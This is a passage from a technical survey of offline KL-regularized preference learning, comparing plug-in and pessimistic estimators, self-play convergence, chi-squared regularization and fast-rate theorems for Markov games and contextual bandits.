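$$\frac{(\eta H^5+\eta^3H^9)\,C_{\text{uni}}\,\log(|\mathcal G|/\delta)}{n} .$$

Setting $H=1$ recovers the one-step bound of Zhang and colleagues. The proof is harder with more steps because changing the policy at one step changes which states come up later. It has to transfer average errors from the states one pair of policies reaches to the states another pair reaches. Each transfer introduces a likelihood ratio at every step, and these ratios multiply.

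To keep their product below $e$, the theorem assumes a strong penalty. Write $p_{\min}$ for the smallest positive probability that either player's reference gives to any action. The printed condition is

$$\eta\;\le\;\frac{1}{4H^2\big(1+\eta^{-1}\log(1/p_{\min})\big)} .$$

Multiplying both sides by $1+\eta^{-1}\log(1/p_{\min})$ turns this into

$$\eta+\log(1/p_{\min})\;\le\;\frac{1}{4H^2} .$$

The right side is at most $0.25$. If a reference policy randomizes between two actions in any state, the rarer one has probability at most $1/2$, so $\log(1/p_{\min})$ is at least $0.69$ and no value of $\eta$ satisfies the condition. Only references that always play one fixed action in each state satisfy it. The KL penalty then rules out every other action, so the players have nothing to decide and the duality gap is zero without any data. As printed, the theorem gives no fast rate for any game in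 which a player has a choice.

The fault looks repairable. The term $\log(1/p_{\min})$ enters where the proof bounds the opponent's penalty. The proof allows an opponent who always plays the reference's rarest action, at a penalty of $\log(1/p_{\min})/\eta$. But the learned and equilibrium policies all have the softmax form, and for these

$$\frac1\eta\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}=q(a)-\frac1\eta\log Z\;\le\;\max_{a'} q(a')-\min_{a'} q(a') .$$

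The penalty therefore never exceeds the spread of the expected payoffs, no matter how rare some actions are. A condition that depends only on $\eta$ and $H$ seems achievable, but it would require reworking the proof, and the powers of $H$ might change.

Even so, the repaired theorem would cover only very strong penalties as long as the proof multiplies ratios step by step. Deleting the term would leave $\eta\le1/(4H^2)$, which is $0.01$ for five steps. An action could then be at most about 1.1 times as likely in equilibrium as under the reference policy.

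### Chance and coverage over several steps

The multi-step theory is more developed for a single learner. Liu (2026), in *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions*, considers a finite problem with $K$ state–action pairs, unknown random transitions and rewards between 0 and 1. The process stops with a fixed probability after each step and lasts $H$ steps on average.

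Liu starts from the fact that a policy's regularized loss equals $1/\eta$ times the KL divergence between the paths it produces and those of the optimal policy. This is the multi-step form of the identity behind the one-step proofs. It also holds in a game if the opponent's policy is fixed, because the other player then faces an ordinary decision problem.

Suppose that the data cover the optimal regularized policy with a density ratio of at most $C$. Liu proves that for small $\epsilon$, every method needs at least a constant times

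$$\frac{K\,C\,H^3}{\epsilon\,\max\{\epsilon,\,1/\eta\}}$$

samples on some problems. The maximum shows where the fast rate begins. For errors larger than $1/\eta$, the number of samples grows like $1/\epsilon^2$, and for smaller errors it grows like $1/\epsilon$. A weak penalty therefore postpones the fast rate. Liu also gives a pessimistic method that matches this bound up to logarithms when $\eta\le0.71/H$. For weaker penalties, the general guarantee has a factor of $H^4$ instead of $H^3$. So the fast rate does survive several steps and random transitions, at least for one learner with good coverage.

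Learning from the reference policy's data is harder with several steps than with one. If transitions are deterministic and the number of steps is fixed at $H$, the optimal policy makes no path more than $e^{\eta H}$ times as likely as the reference does. This is because the log-ratios at the individual steps add up to $\eta$ times the total reward minus a constant, and the total reward is at most $H$. Multiplying the worst ratio at each step would instead give a bound of about $e^{\eta H^2}$. At $H=10$ and $\eta=0.1$, the two bounds are about 2.7 and 22,000.

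Random transitions add a luck term to this sum, and that term has no such limit. Liu's example is a chain of states with two actions. "Go" leads to a large prize half the time and otherwise to the next state in the chain, while "quit" ends with nothing. The reference picks each action half the time. The prize makes the optimal policy choose "go" more often in every state, so it is also more likely to go many times in a row and miss the prize each time, even though such a run earns nothing. If $\eta H=1$ and the chain is long, the optimal policy chooses "go" about 67% of the time. A run of ten misses is then about 19 times as likely as under the reference, and the ratio grows with the length of the run.

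Liu shows that coverage nevertheless deteriorates only gradually. If an event has probability $p$ under the optimal policy, its probability under the reference is at least

$$e^{-2.75\,\eta H}\;p^{\,1+6\eta H} .$$

With $\eta H=0.1$, an event that occurs 1% of the time under the optimal policy occurs at least about 0.05% of the time under the reference policy. The proof bounds the likelihood ratio of the whole path on average, so it doesn't need to multiply worst-case ratios. Liu notes that the existing analysis of Markov games does multiply them.

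With this bound, the pessimistic method can learn from reference data without any further coverage assumption when $\eta\le0.71/H$, but the number of samples grows like $(1/\epsilon)^{1+6\eta H}$. The exponent is $1.6$ at $\eta H=0.1$ and reaches 2 at $\eta H=1/6$, which is no better than the slow rate. Some increase in the exponent is unavoidable, since for $\eta H\le1$ Liu constructs problems on which every method needs an exponent of at least $1+\kappa\eta H$. However, $\kappa$ is below $0.14$, far less than the 6 in the upper bound, and Liu estimates that the extra factor in the lower bound becomes large only when $H/\epsilon$ exceeds about $10^7$. In a one-step game, reference data increase the constant but leave the exponent at 1.

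Markov games probably belong with the harder case, because the opponent's random choices act as random transitions from one player's point of view, even if the environment is deterministic. Liu doesn't prove anything about games, but a bound on whole paths is a natural candidate to replace the step-by-step product that made ROSE's condition restrictive.

Liu's last theorem shows that when the penalty is weak, the plug-in estimator's expected loss can be at least 9% of the highest possible total reward, however large $n$ is. In the example, the learner makes one decision, which leads to a permanently good or a permanently bad state. The reference plays one main action half the time, and that action leads to the good state with probability $3/4$. It divides the other half equally among about $n/H$ rare actions, each of which leads there with probability $1/2$. Each rare action appears about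 once in the data, and many reach the good state on their only trial, so their estimated success probability is 1. In a typical dataset, the plug-in estimator puts at least half its weight on such actions.

This doesn't contradict the $1/n$ theorems. The number of actions grows with the dataset, so $\log|\mathcal G|$ grows too and the bounds don't go to zero. The example also requires $\eta H$ to be at least 35, and more as the number of actions grows. Liu's pessimistic method succeeds on the same data. Liu leaves open whether pessimism is also needed when the penalty is strong. In Liu's one simulated comparison, with $\eta H=1/8$, the plug-in estimator lost less than either of two pessimistic versions, though Liu notes that this family of problems can't settle the question.

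### Computing the equilibrium by self-play

The plug-in estimator has to solve the fitted game. Zhang and colleagues do this by self-play, in which the two players repeatedly adjust to each other. Each update uses the fitted payoffs, so it requires computation but no new comparisons.

Both players start from the reference policy. If $q_t(a)$ is the fitted expected payoff of response $a$ against the opponent's current policy, the mirror-descent update is

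$$\pi_{t+1}(a)\;\propto\;\pi_t(a)^{1-s_t}\,\Big[\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,e^{\eta q_t(a)}\Big]^{s_t} ,\qquad 0<s_t\le1 .$$

The expression in brackets is the best response to the opponent's current policy, up to normalization. Each update moves the policy a fraction $s_t$ of the way to this best response on a logarithmic scale. OPMD uses the same interpolation in potential games. SOS-MD, the self-play version of ROSE, applies this update in every state with $s_t=2/(t+2)$, so the steps shrink over time.

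How fast does this converge in a one-step preference game? Let $D_t$ be the KL divergence $\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\|\pi_t)$ from the fitted equilibrium to the current policy. The same cancellation as in the stability lemma removes the players' effect on each other, which leaves

$$D_{t+1}\;\le\;(1-s_t)\,D_t+2\eta^2s_t^2 .$$

The first term is progress toward the equilibrium, and the second is the error from taking a step of finite length. With $s_t=2/(t+2)$, this gives $D_T\le8\eta^2/(T+1)$. By Pinsker's inequality, the final policy is within about $4\eta/\sqrt T$ of the fitted equilibrium, and the duality gap increases by order $\eta/\sqrt T$. Zhang and colleagues state the same $1/\sqrt T$ dependence for their last iterate, the policy the players hold at the end. With a guarantee for the last iterate, the developer doesn't have to store and average all the earlier policies.

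However, the number of updates $T$ must be of order $n^2$ to reduce this optimization error to the order of the statistical error, $1/n$. With 10,000 comparisons and $\eta=1$, that is about 100 million updates. By this bound, the fast rate needs less data but far more computation.

The shrinking steps are responsible for this, and a constant step does much better. Take $s=1/(1+\eta^2)$ in every update. After the cancellation, only one harmful term remains, the product of how far the policy has just moved and how far it still is from the equilibrium. With this step size, the strong convexity of the penalty absorbs that product completely, and

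$$D_{t+1}\;\le\;\frac{\eta^2}{1+\eta^2}\,D_t .$$

The divergence now shrinks geometrically, so the number of updates grows only with $(1+\eta^2)\log n$. At $\eta=1$, each update at least halves the divergence, and a few dozen updates are enough for 10,000 comparisons. At $\eta=62.5$, the value from the summarization experiments, the same number of comparisons requires on the order of 100,000 updates.

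These counts assume that every update is computed exactly for every prompt, using the expected payoff of every possible response. A language model can only approximate such an update by sampling responses and taking gradient steps, and the bounds don't include the resulting error. The geometric rate also depends on the game being zero-sum. In a general-sum game with a weak penalty, the players' policies may never converge, which is why GAMD returns a mixture of the policies from all its rounds and loses the fast rate.

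## Pessimistic estimation and the claim that the KL penalty replaces it

The plug-in estimator treats the fitted payoffs as correct, however the learner computes the equilibrium. If the fit overestimates the payoff of a response that the data hardly cover, the learner plays that response too often. Ye and colleagues avoid the plug-in estimator because they expect a policy optimized against a fitted preference model to exploit the model's errors and do worse by the true preferences, a problem known as overoptimization. They use pessimism instead, the standard remedy in offline reinforcement learning, and evaluate each policy by the worst case consistent with the data. The 2026 papers omit this step, and Chen and colleagues justify omitting it by describing the KL penalty as "implicit pessimism".

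### Planning for the worst plausible preferences

The offline method of Ye and colleagues is PELHF (Pessimistic Equilibrium Learning from Human Feedback). It first fits a preference model by maximum likelihood, choosing the candidate that gives the recorded wins and losses the highest probability. It then keeps every candidate that nearly agrees with this fit on the data. In terms of the payoff $g$, with $\hat g$ for the fit, the plausible set is

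$$\widehat{\mathcal G}=\Big\{g\in\mathcal G:\ \sum_{i=1}^n\big(g(x_i,a_i,b_i)-\hat g(x_i,a_i,b_i)\big)^2\le4\log(|\mathcal G|/\delta)\Big\}.$$

With probability at least $1-\delta$, this set contains the true payoff. The limit on the right doesn't grow with $n$, so the average squared disagreement that the set allows shrinks like $1/n$. Finally, PELHF returns the policy with the best worst case:

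$$\hat\pi\in\arg\max_{\pi_1}\ \min_{\pi_2}\ \min_{g\in\widehat{\mathcal G}}\ J(g,\pi_1,\pi_2).$$

Every plausible game has value zero by antisymmetry, so $-\min_{\pi_2}J(g,\pi_1,\pi_2)$ is the amount by which $\pi_1$ would fall short of the equilibrium value if $g$ were the true game. PELHF chooses the policy that minimizes the largest shortfall over all plausible games.

In the two-response example, the plausible set is an interval of values for $v$, the payoff of $a$ against $b$. The worst cases are the two ends of the interval, and PELHF picks the policy that does equally badly at both. This policy plays $a$ with probability equal to the average of $a$'s equilibrium probability over the interval. Suppose $\eta=5$, the true $v$ is $0.6$, and the estimate after 100 comparisons is $0.68$. If the interval extends two standard errors either way, from $0.52$ to $0.84$, PELHF plays $a$ with probability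 $0.76$. The plug-in estimator plays it with probability $0.77$, so pessimism hardly changes the policy when the data are informative.

Ye and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the shortfall of PELHF's policy in the true game is at most

$$8\sqrt{\frac{2\,C\log(|\mathcal G|/\delta)}{n}},\qquad C=\max_{\pi_2}\ \sup_{g\in\mathcal G}\ \frac{\big(\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho,\,a\sim\pi^\star,\,b\sim\pi_2}\big[g-\hat g\big]\big)^2}{\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho,\,(a,b)\sim\mu}\big[(g-\hat g)^2\big]} .$$

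The constant is 8 rather than their 4 because the range of $g$ is twice that of a win probability. In the numerator, one player follows the equilibrium policy and the other can follow any policy, as in unilateral coverage. Their refined bound doesn't have to use the worst opponent. If the data cover that opponent poorly, the bound can use a better-covered one and add the difference between the player's pessimistically estimated payoffs against the two.

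### The five-term proof

Let the pessimistic value $\underline J(\pi_1,\pi_2)$ be the smallest value of $J(g,\pi_1,\pi_2)$ over $g$ in the plausible set, and let $J(\pi_1,\pi_2)$ be the value under the true payoff. The proof uses three opponents: $\pi^\dagger$, the true best reply to $\hat\pi$, and $\tilde\pi$ and $\tilde\pi^\star$, the most damaging replies to $\hat\pi$ and $\pi^\star$ respectively under $\underline J$. The shortfall $J(\pi^\star,\pi^\star)-J(\hat\pi,\pi^\dagger)$ is the sum of five differences.

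| Term | Difference | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| $q_1$ | $J(\pi^\star,\pi^\star)-J(\pi^\star,\tilde\pi^\star)$ | At most 0, because $\pi^\star$ is the true best reply to itself |
| $q_2$ | $J(\pi^\star,\tilde\pi^\star)-\underline J(\pi^\star,\tilde\pi^\star)$ | At least 0: how far pessimism undervalues $\pi^\star$ |
| $q_3$ | $\underline J(\pi^\star,\tilde\pi^\star)-\underline J(\hat\pi,\tilde\pi)$ | At most 0, because $\hat\pi$ has the best worst case |
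| $q_4$ | $\underline J(\hat\pi,\tilde\pi)-\underline J(\hat\pi,\pi^\dagger)$ | At most 0, because $\tilde\pi$ is the worst opponent under $\underline J$ |
| $q_5$ | $\underline J(\hat\pi,\pi^\dagger)-J(\hat\pi,\pi^\dagger)$ | At most 0, because the true payoff is in the plausible set |

Only $q_2$ can be positive. It compares the true payoff with another plausible payoff on a single pair of policies, $\pi^\star$ and $\tilde\pi^\star$. On the data, each payoff has a mean squared difference from $\hat g$ of order $\log(|\mathcal G|/\delta)/n$. The coverage coefficient converts this into a bound on the squared error under the pair of policies, and taking the square root gives the slow $1/\sqrt{n}$ rate.

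Pessimism helps in $q_5$. The learner may be badly wrong about its own policy $\hat\pi$, but only by undervaluing it, so the data don't have to cover $\hat\pi$. Without a KL penalty, this protection can determine whether the learner succeeds. Suppose $y_1$ ties with both $y_2$ and $y_3$, while $y_3$ always beats $y_2$. Always playing $y_1$ is an equilibrium policy, and data that compare $y_1$ with each of the others satisfy unilateral coverage for it. But these data don't compare $y_2$ with $y_3$, so the fit may have $y_2$ winning. About half the time, noise also makes $y_2$ look slightly better than $y_1$. When both happen, the plug-in estimator always plays $y_2$ and loses every time to an opponent who plays $y_3$, however large $n$ is. A pessimistic learner considers the possibility that either of $y_2$ and $y_3$ beats the other, so it plays $y_1$.

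### Where the slow rate comes from

Zhang and colleagues review this decomposition and note that it typically yields only the slow rate. The rate is slow because the proof bounds $q_2$ on its own and discards $q_1$. With a KL penalty, $q_1$ equals $-\mathrm{KL}(\tilde\pi^\star\|\pi^\star)/\eta$, averaged over prompts, which cancels the first-order part of $q_2$.

To see this, add the two terms. The value $J(\pi^\star,\tilde\pi^\star)$ drops out, and $J(\pi^\star,\pi^\star)=0$, so

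$$q_1+q_2=\max_{g\in\widehat{\mathcal G}}\Big(-\min_{\pi_2}J(g,\pi^\star,\pi_2)\Big).$$

This is the largest shortfall of the true equilibrium policy in any plausible game. Let $B_g$ be the best response to $\pi^\star$ under $g$. By the identity for the loss, the shortfall in game $g$ is $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^\star\|B_g)/\eta$, averaged over prompts. The policy $\pi^\star$ is also a best response to $\pi^\star$, but under the true payoff. The two policies therefore face the same opponent, and their logits differ only by $\eta$ times the difference in expected payoffs. The softmax bound gives

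$$q_1+q_2\;\le\;\frac\eta2\,\max_{g\in\widehat{\mathcal G}}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}\Big[\max_a\big|g_{\pi^\star}(a)-g^\star_{\pi^\star}(a)\big|^2\Big].$$

Unilateral coverage turns the right side into $\frac\eta2C_{\text{uni}}$ times a mean squared difference on the data distribution, which is of order $\log(|\mathcal G|/\delta)/n$ for every plausible $g$. The other three terms are still at most zero. PELHF, without any change to the algorithm, therefore has a shortfall of order

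$$\frac{\eta\,C_{\text{uni}}\log(|\mathcal G|/\delta)}{n}.$$

So the slow rate comes from the published proof, not from pessimism. The factor $\eta$ is smaller than the $\eta+\eta^3$ in the plug-in theorem because this argument doesn't require bounding the distance between $\hat\pi$ and $\pi^\star$. Both results are upper bounds, so the smaller factor doesn't show that PELHF performs better.

The two-response example is consistent with this. After 100 comparisons, the regularized duality gap is about $0.0046$ for PELHF and $0.0061$ for the plug-in estimator. After 400 comparisons with an estimate one standard error too high, the gaps are about $0.0014$ and $0.0016$. Quadrupling the data reduces both gaps by a factor of more than three, whereas a slow rate would only halve them.

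Ye and colleagues also analyze a second pessimistic method, which subtracts an uncertainty bonus from the fitted payoff of each pair. Their bound for it has the same slow term, minus $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^\star\|\hat\pi)/\eta$. Subtracting this divergence can't improve the rate by itself. When the learned policy is within about $1/\sqrt n$ of the equilibrium, the divergence is only of order $1/n$, too small to offset a term of order $1/\sqrt n$. The stability lemma gives a faster rate, because lowering the payoffs by a bonus of order $1/\sqrt n$ produces another zero-sum game whose payoffs are wrong by order $1/\sqrt n$. If the learner also keeps the lowered payoffs within $[-1,1]$, the plug-in proof applies to that game and gives a gap of order $1/n$ under unilateral coverage. Intuitively, the bonus reduces the estimated values of $\pi^\star$ and $\hat\pi$ by nearly the same amount, but the slow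 bound includes only the reduction for $\pi^\star$.

The improvement from $1/\sqrt n$ to $1/n$ comes from the curvature of the KL penalty, which was already part of the game that Ye and colleagues studied. It doesn't come from giving up pessimism, since some pessimistic methods, including Liu's, also have proven fast rates for a single learner.

### The KL penalty as implicit pessimism

Even if pessimism isn't slow, it may be unnecessary. Zhang and colleagues claim that efficient learning in regularized games doesn't need explicit pessimism, and they prove this under unilateral coverage. Chen and colleagues go further and say that the KL penalty itself does what pessimism used to do. They argue that under the Gibbs form, a response the reference almost never gives receives negligible probability "regardless of the estimated Q-value", where the Q-value is the payoff including later steps.

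This is exactly right for a response with reference probability zero, and in a one-step game the probability of a rare response can grow by a factor of at most $e^{2\eta}$. When the data also come from the reference, this limit resembles pessimism. A response with reference probability $1/(2n)$ appears on average once among the $2n$ responses in the data, and the learned policy gives it a probability of at most $e^{2\eta}/(2n)$. At $\eta=1$ and $n=10{,}000$, that is about $0.04\%$. The penalty also discourages the opponent from using responses that are rare under the reference.

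At $\eta=5$, the same calculation gives a limit above 1, which doesn't constrain a probability. So $\eta$ determines whether "negligible" reference probabilities stay negligible.

Unlike the KL penalty, a pessimistic correction depends on the amount of data. It is large where comparisons are few and disappears as they accumulate, so a learner that uses one will eventually play a good but unusual response as often as the target requires. The KL penalty is part of the target and depends only on the distance from the reference, so it does not shrink with more data. At $\eta=5$, raising a response from probability $0.01$ to $0.60$ incurs a penalty of about $0.42$, whether the data contain no comparisons of it or a million.

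### An example with a missing comparison

Suppose the reference gives response $b$ with probability $0.99$ and $c$ with probability $0.01$, and the data contain no comparison between them. This happens if the behavior policy always gives $b$. It can also happen by chance when both responses in each comparison come from the reference. About 2% of comparisons then pair $b$ with $c$, so a dataset of 100 comparisons has no such pair about 14% of the time.

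The data fit every payoff of $c$ against $b$ equally well. Suppose the fitted function happens to say $+1$, meaning that $c$ always wins. With two responses the opponent drops out, so the plug-in policy satisfies

$$\frac{\hat\pi(c)}{\hat\pi(b)}=\frac{0.01}{0.99}\,e^{\eta}.$$

At $\eta=5$ it plays $c$ 60% of the time, and at $\eta=1$ about 3%. A learner that assumes the worst about $c$ replaces $+1$ by $-1$ and almost never plays it. But if $c$ might always win, playing $b$ is risky too, because the opponent could play $c$. PELHF therefore plays $c$ somewhat more often than the reference does. The table gives the regularized duality gap when both players use the learned policy.

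| Learner | $\eta$ | Probability of $c$ | Gap if $c$ always loses | Gap if $c$ always wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plug-in, fitted payoff $+1$ | 5 | 0.60 | 2.03 | 0 |
| Assumed payoff $-1$ | 5 | 0.0001 | 0 | 0.37 |
| PELHF | 5 | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Plug-in, fitted payoff $+1$ | 1 | 0.027 | 0.060 | 0 |
| Assumed payoff $-1$ | 1 | 0.004 | 0 | 0.032 |
| PELHF | 1 | 0.012 | 0.011 | 0.011 |

At $\eta=5$, the penalty doesn't substitute for pessimistic estimation. The plug-in estimator's worst-case gap is about nine times PELHF's. It is also far worse than that of ignoring the data and returning the reference policy, which is at most $0.34$. At $\eta=1$, the plug-in estimator's largest possible error is small, but the reference policy's gap is then at most $0.014$. A strong penalty limits the harm from estimation errors mainly because it makes the reference policy nearly optimal.

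No learner can guarantee a small gap here, because the data don't show whether $c$ wins. PELHF's $0.23$ is the best possible guarantee at $\eta=5$. The fast-rate theorems exclude this situation by assuming coverage. If the behavior policy never writes $c$, the unilateral coverage coefficient is infinite and the bound is vacuous. If the comparison is missing by chance, the coefficient is finite, but 100 comparisons are too few for a strong guarantee.

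The coverage assumption also provides some of the protection that pessimism gave in the example with $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$. With a KL penalty at $\eta=5$ and a uniform reference policy, the equilibrium plays $y_3$ about 52% of the time. Unilateral coverage therefore requires comparisons of $y_2$ with $y_3$, which it didn't require when the unregularized equilibrium always played $y_1$. The learner finds out from these comparisons that $y_3$ beats $y_2$, so it doesn't need a pessimistic guess.

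The KL penalty does replace pessimism in one step of the proof. The five-term argument uses pessimism to avoid requiring that the data cover the learned policy, and the plug-in proof uses the stability lemma for the same purpose. But the lemma doesn't make the learner cautious about responses missing from the data.

### When a penalty does act as pessimism

Two years before the fast-rate papers, *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* argued that the KL penalty is too weak to prevent overoptimization. Most of the paper concerns a single learner under the Bradley–Terry model, with data from the reference policy. The paper measures success there by reward alone, without subtracting the KL penalty, so the learner may choose the penalty's weight $\beta$ (which corresponds to $1/\eta$) according to the amount of data.

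The paper proposes penalizing the $\chi^2$ divergence because it measures how unreliable a fitted reward becomes away from the data. Let $e(a)$ be the error in the fitted reward of $a$ for a fixed prompt, leaving aside that comparisons determine rewards only up to a constant. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}|e(a)|=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big[\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}|e(a)|\Big]\le\sqrt{C^\pi\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e(a)^2\big]},\qquad C^\pi=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\Big[\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}\Big].$$

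The average density ratio $C^\pi$ is the $\chi^2$ divergence up to a constant scaling and shift. Let $\varepsilon^2$ be the mean squared error under the reference. Since $\sqrt{C^\pi\varepsilon^2}\le\beta C^\pi+\varepsilon^2/(4\beta)$, a penalty of $\beta C^\pi$ offsets the error at the learned policy, whatever that policy is, and leaves only $\varepsilon^2/(4\beta)$. The penalty also discourages the learner from choosing a good policy $\pi'$, which adds about $\beta C^{\pi'}$ to the error. Choosing $\beta$ to balance these two terms gives an error of order $\sqrt{C^{\pi'}/n}$. This is the slow rate, but it requires the data to cover only $\pi'$.

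A KL penalty can't absorb the error in this way because it grows only with the logarithm of the density ratio. Suppose a policy moves half its probability to a response that the reference gives with probability $1/(2n)$. With $n=10{,}000$, the average density ratio is about 5,000, but the KL divergence is only about $4.3$.

An example in the paper has four responses. The reference policy gives $a_0$, a safe response with reward $1/2$, half the time. It gives $a_1$ and $a_2$ with probability $1/(2n)$ each, and $a_3$, with reward 0, the rest of the time. One of the two rare responses has reward 1 and the other has reward 0. For large $n$, there is about a 14% chance that neither appears in the data, and the fit may then favor the wrong one. If it does and the KL weight is $1/(2\log n)$, the learner plays the wrong rare response about half the time, and more often with a smaller weight. Its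 reward is then lower than the safe response's by at least about $1/4$, however large $n$ is. A $\chi^2$ penalty with weight of order $1/\sqrt n$ keeps this loss to order $1/\sqrt n$.

In this example, doubling the KL weight to $1/\log n$ also reduces the loss to about $1/\sqrt n$, so the example alone doesn't rule out KL regularization. The paper uses a more elaborate construction to extend the failure to every KL weight.

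Its algorithm, χPO, modifies direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model and has a KL penalty built in. χPO adds a $\chi^2$ term to the KL term, so the limit on how much more likely a response can become grows linearly with $\eta$ instead of exponentially. For payoffs in $[-1,1]$ and $\beta=1/\eta$, no response can become more than $1+2\eta$ times as likely as under the reference. At $\eta=5$ this limit is 11, compared with 22,026 for KL alone. In the missing-comparison example, the combined penalty reduces the probability of $c$ from 60% to about 4.4%.

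But the learner would play $c$ only 4.4% of the time even if a million comparisons had shown that $c$ always wins. Like the KL penalty, the $\chi^2$ penalty does not by itself depend on the amount of data. It works as pessimism because the data come from the reference, so distance from the reference measures coverage, and because its weight decreases as $n$ grows. The fast-rate theorems, by contrast, keep $\eta$ fixed and allow the data to come from another policy.

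In the paper's experiments, a model with 1 billion parameters learned to summarize posts, and GPT-4o judged its summaries against a baseline. With $\beta=0.05$ and one pass over the data, χPO won 56.5% of comparisons and DPO won 55.8%, a difference within the noise. After four passes at the same $\beta$, χPO won 48.0% and DPO won 38.0%. With $\beta=0.005$ and one pass, χPO won 50.6% and DPO won 14.7%. Evidently, a KL penalty with a small weight did not prevent overoptimization. However, χPO regularizes more strongly at the same $\beta$, which explains part of its advantage, and the two methods performed about equally well at their best settings.

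For general preferences, where covering a single policy is not enough, the paper combines the $\chi^2$ penalty with self-play. The learner fits a preference model by least squares, then repeatedly improves its policy against its own current version. Given enough unlabeled response pairs, the unregularized duality gap is bounded for every $C\ge1$ by the sum of two terms. The first is of order $C/\sqrt n$, and the second is what an opponent can gain by using policies whose $\chi^2$ divergence from the reference exceeds $C$. The second term is small when the condition discussed earlier holds, that some well-covered reply is nearly as effective as the best one.

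The self-play method is pessimistic without using an explicit plausible set. It is easier to implement than PELHF because it only solves ordinary regression problems, whereas PELHF has to search over policies and preference models together. With enough unlabeled pairs, the self-play method's penalty weight is about $1/\sqrt n$, which shrinks to zero as the data grow. The learner therefore approaches the unregularized equilibrium when the data cover the relevant replies, but it is only guaranteed to do so at the slow rate.

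## What KL-regularized bandits show about pessimism and coverage

In a preference game, the opponent makes it hard to distinguish the effect of the KL penalty from that of pessimism. A KL-regularized contextual bandit separates the two because it has only one player. The learner sees a prompt, gives a response $a$ and receives a noisy reward with mean $r(a)$ between 0 and 1. The objective is to maximize average reward minus $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})/\eta$, and the optimal policy again has the Gibbs form, $\pi^\star(a)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,e^{\eta r(a)}$.

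Rewards have a range half as wide as that of the payoff $g$, so the optimal policy stays within a factor of $e^{\eta}$ of the reference. The offline results below assume that the reference policy also generated the data. A policy's loss is how far its penalized reward falls below the maximum.

### Two ways to reach the slow rate

Suppose the learner fits a reward $\hat r$ and plays the Gibbs policy $\hat\pi$ for it. For a fixed prompt, the loss is exactly

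$$\sum_a\big(\pi^\star(a)-\hat\pi(a)\big)\big(r(a)-\hat r(a)\big)-\frac1\eta\mathrm{KL}(\pi^\star\|\hat\pi).$$

Early proofs dropped the divergence and split the sum into a part with $\pi^\star$ and a part with $\hat\pi$. Without pessimism, both parts can be positive, so the data must cover $\hat\pi$ as well as $\pi^\star$. Because $\hat\pi$ is unknown, in practice this means covering every policy. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024) review this argument in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* and find that it gives an error of order $C_{\text{all}}/\sqrt n$.

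With pessimism, $\hat r$ is never above $r$, so the term with $\hat\pi$ can't be positive and only $\pi^\star$ needs coverage. Xiong and colleagues (2023) used pessimism this way and needed about $d/\epsilon^2$ samples for rewards linear in $d$ features. That rate is the same as without a KL penalty and does not depend on $\eta$.

Each term in the sum is the product of a policy error and a reward error, both of order $1/\sqrt n$, so each term is of order $1/n$. Splitting the sum loses this fast rate.

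### The fast rate without pessimism

Zhao, Ye and colleagues keep the products together. They show that the loss is at most

$$\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\gamma}\big[(\hat r(a)-r(a))^2\big],\qquad \pi_\gamma(a)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,e^{\eta[\gamma\hat r(a)+(1-\gamma)r(a)]},$$

for some $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The policy $\pi_\gamma$ lies on the Gibbs path from $\pi^\star$ to $\hat\pi$, but nobody knows where. To be safe, they assume all-policy coverage, with a coefficient $D^2$ that limits the $D^2$ divergence of every response. A single fit to reference data then takes about $\eta D^2\log N/\epsilon$ samples, where $N$ is the effective number of candidate reward functions.

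The paper's method, two-stage mixed-policy sampling, needs fewer samples than a single fit because it collects data twice. The first stage draws about $\eta^2D^2$ responses from the reference, enough to estimate every reward to within about $1/\eta$. An error of that size changes the logits by about 1, so the policy fitted in the first stage is within a constant factor of every policy on the path. The second stage draws about $\eta/\epsilon$ responses from this fitted policy. At $\eta=5$, $D^2=1000$ and $\epsilon=0.01$, ignoring constants and logarithms, the first stage uses 25,000 samples and the second uses 500, while a single fit would use 500,000.

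An offline learner has no second stage, so its sample complexity bound remains the product $\eta D^2/\epsilon$. For comparisons under the Bradley–Terry model, both stages also need more samples by a factor of $e^B$, where $B$ is the largest possible reward. When one response is much better than the other, it wins almost every time, so the size of the difference is hard to estimate from the outcomes.

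### How pessimism removes the unknown policy

*Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2025) proves the fast rate under single-policy coverage. Its method, KL-PCB, fits the reward by least squares and subtracts a bonus from each response's estimate. The bonus is of order $\sqrt{\log N/n}$ times the square root of the response's $D^2$ divergence, so it is large for responses that the data cover poorly. KL-PCB then outputs the Gibbs policy for the lowered rewards.

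The key step shows that the worst policy on the path is $\pi^\star$ itself. Let $\Delta(a)=\hat r(a)-r(a)$ be the error after subtracting the bonus. With high probability it is never positive. Let $G(\gamma)$ be the mean of $\Delta^2$ under $\pi_\gamma$. Differentiating gives

$$G'(\gamma)=\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_\gamma}\big(\Delta,\Delta^2\big).$$

When $\Delta$ is at most zero, a more negative $\Delta$ goes with a larger $\Delta^2$, so the covariance is never positive. The mean squared error therefore falls along the path and is largest at $\pi^\star$, where $\gamma=0$. Intuitively, moving from $\pi^\star$ toward $\hat\pi$ puts less weight on the responses the learner undervalues most, so their errors matter less. The loss is then at most $\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi^\star}[\Delta(a)^2]$, and about $\eta D^2_{\pi^\star}\log N/\epsilon$ samples suffice, where $D^2_{\pi^\star}$ averages the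 $D^2$ divergence over the optimal policy alone.

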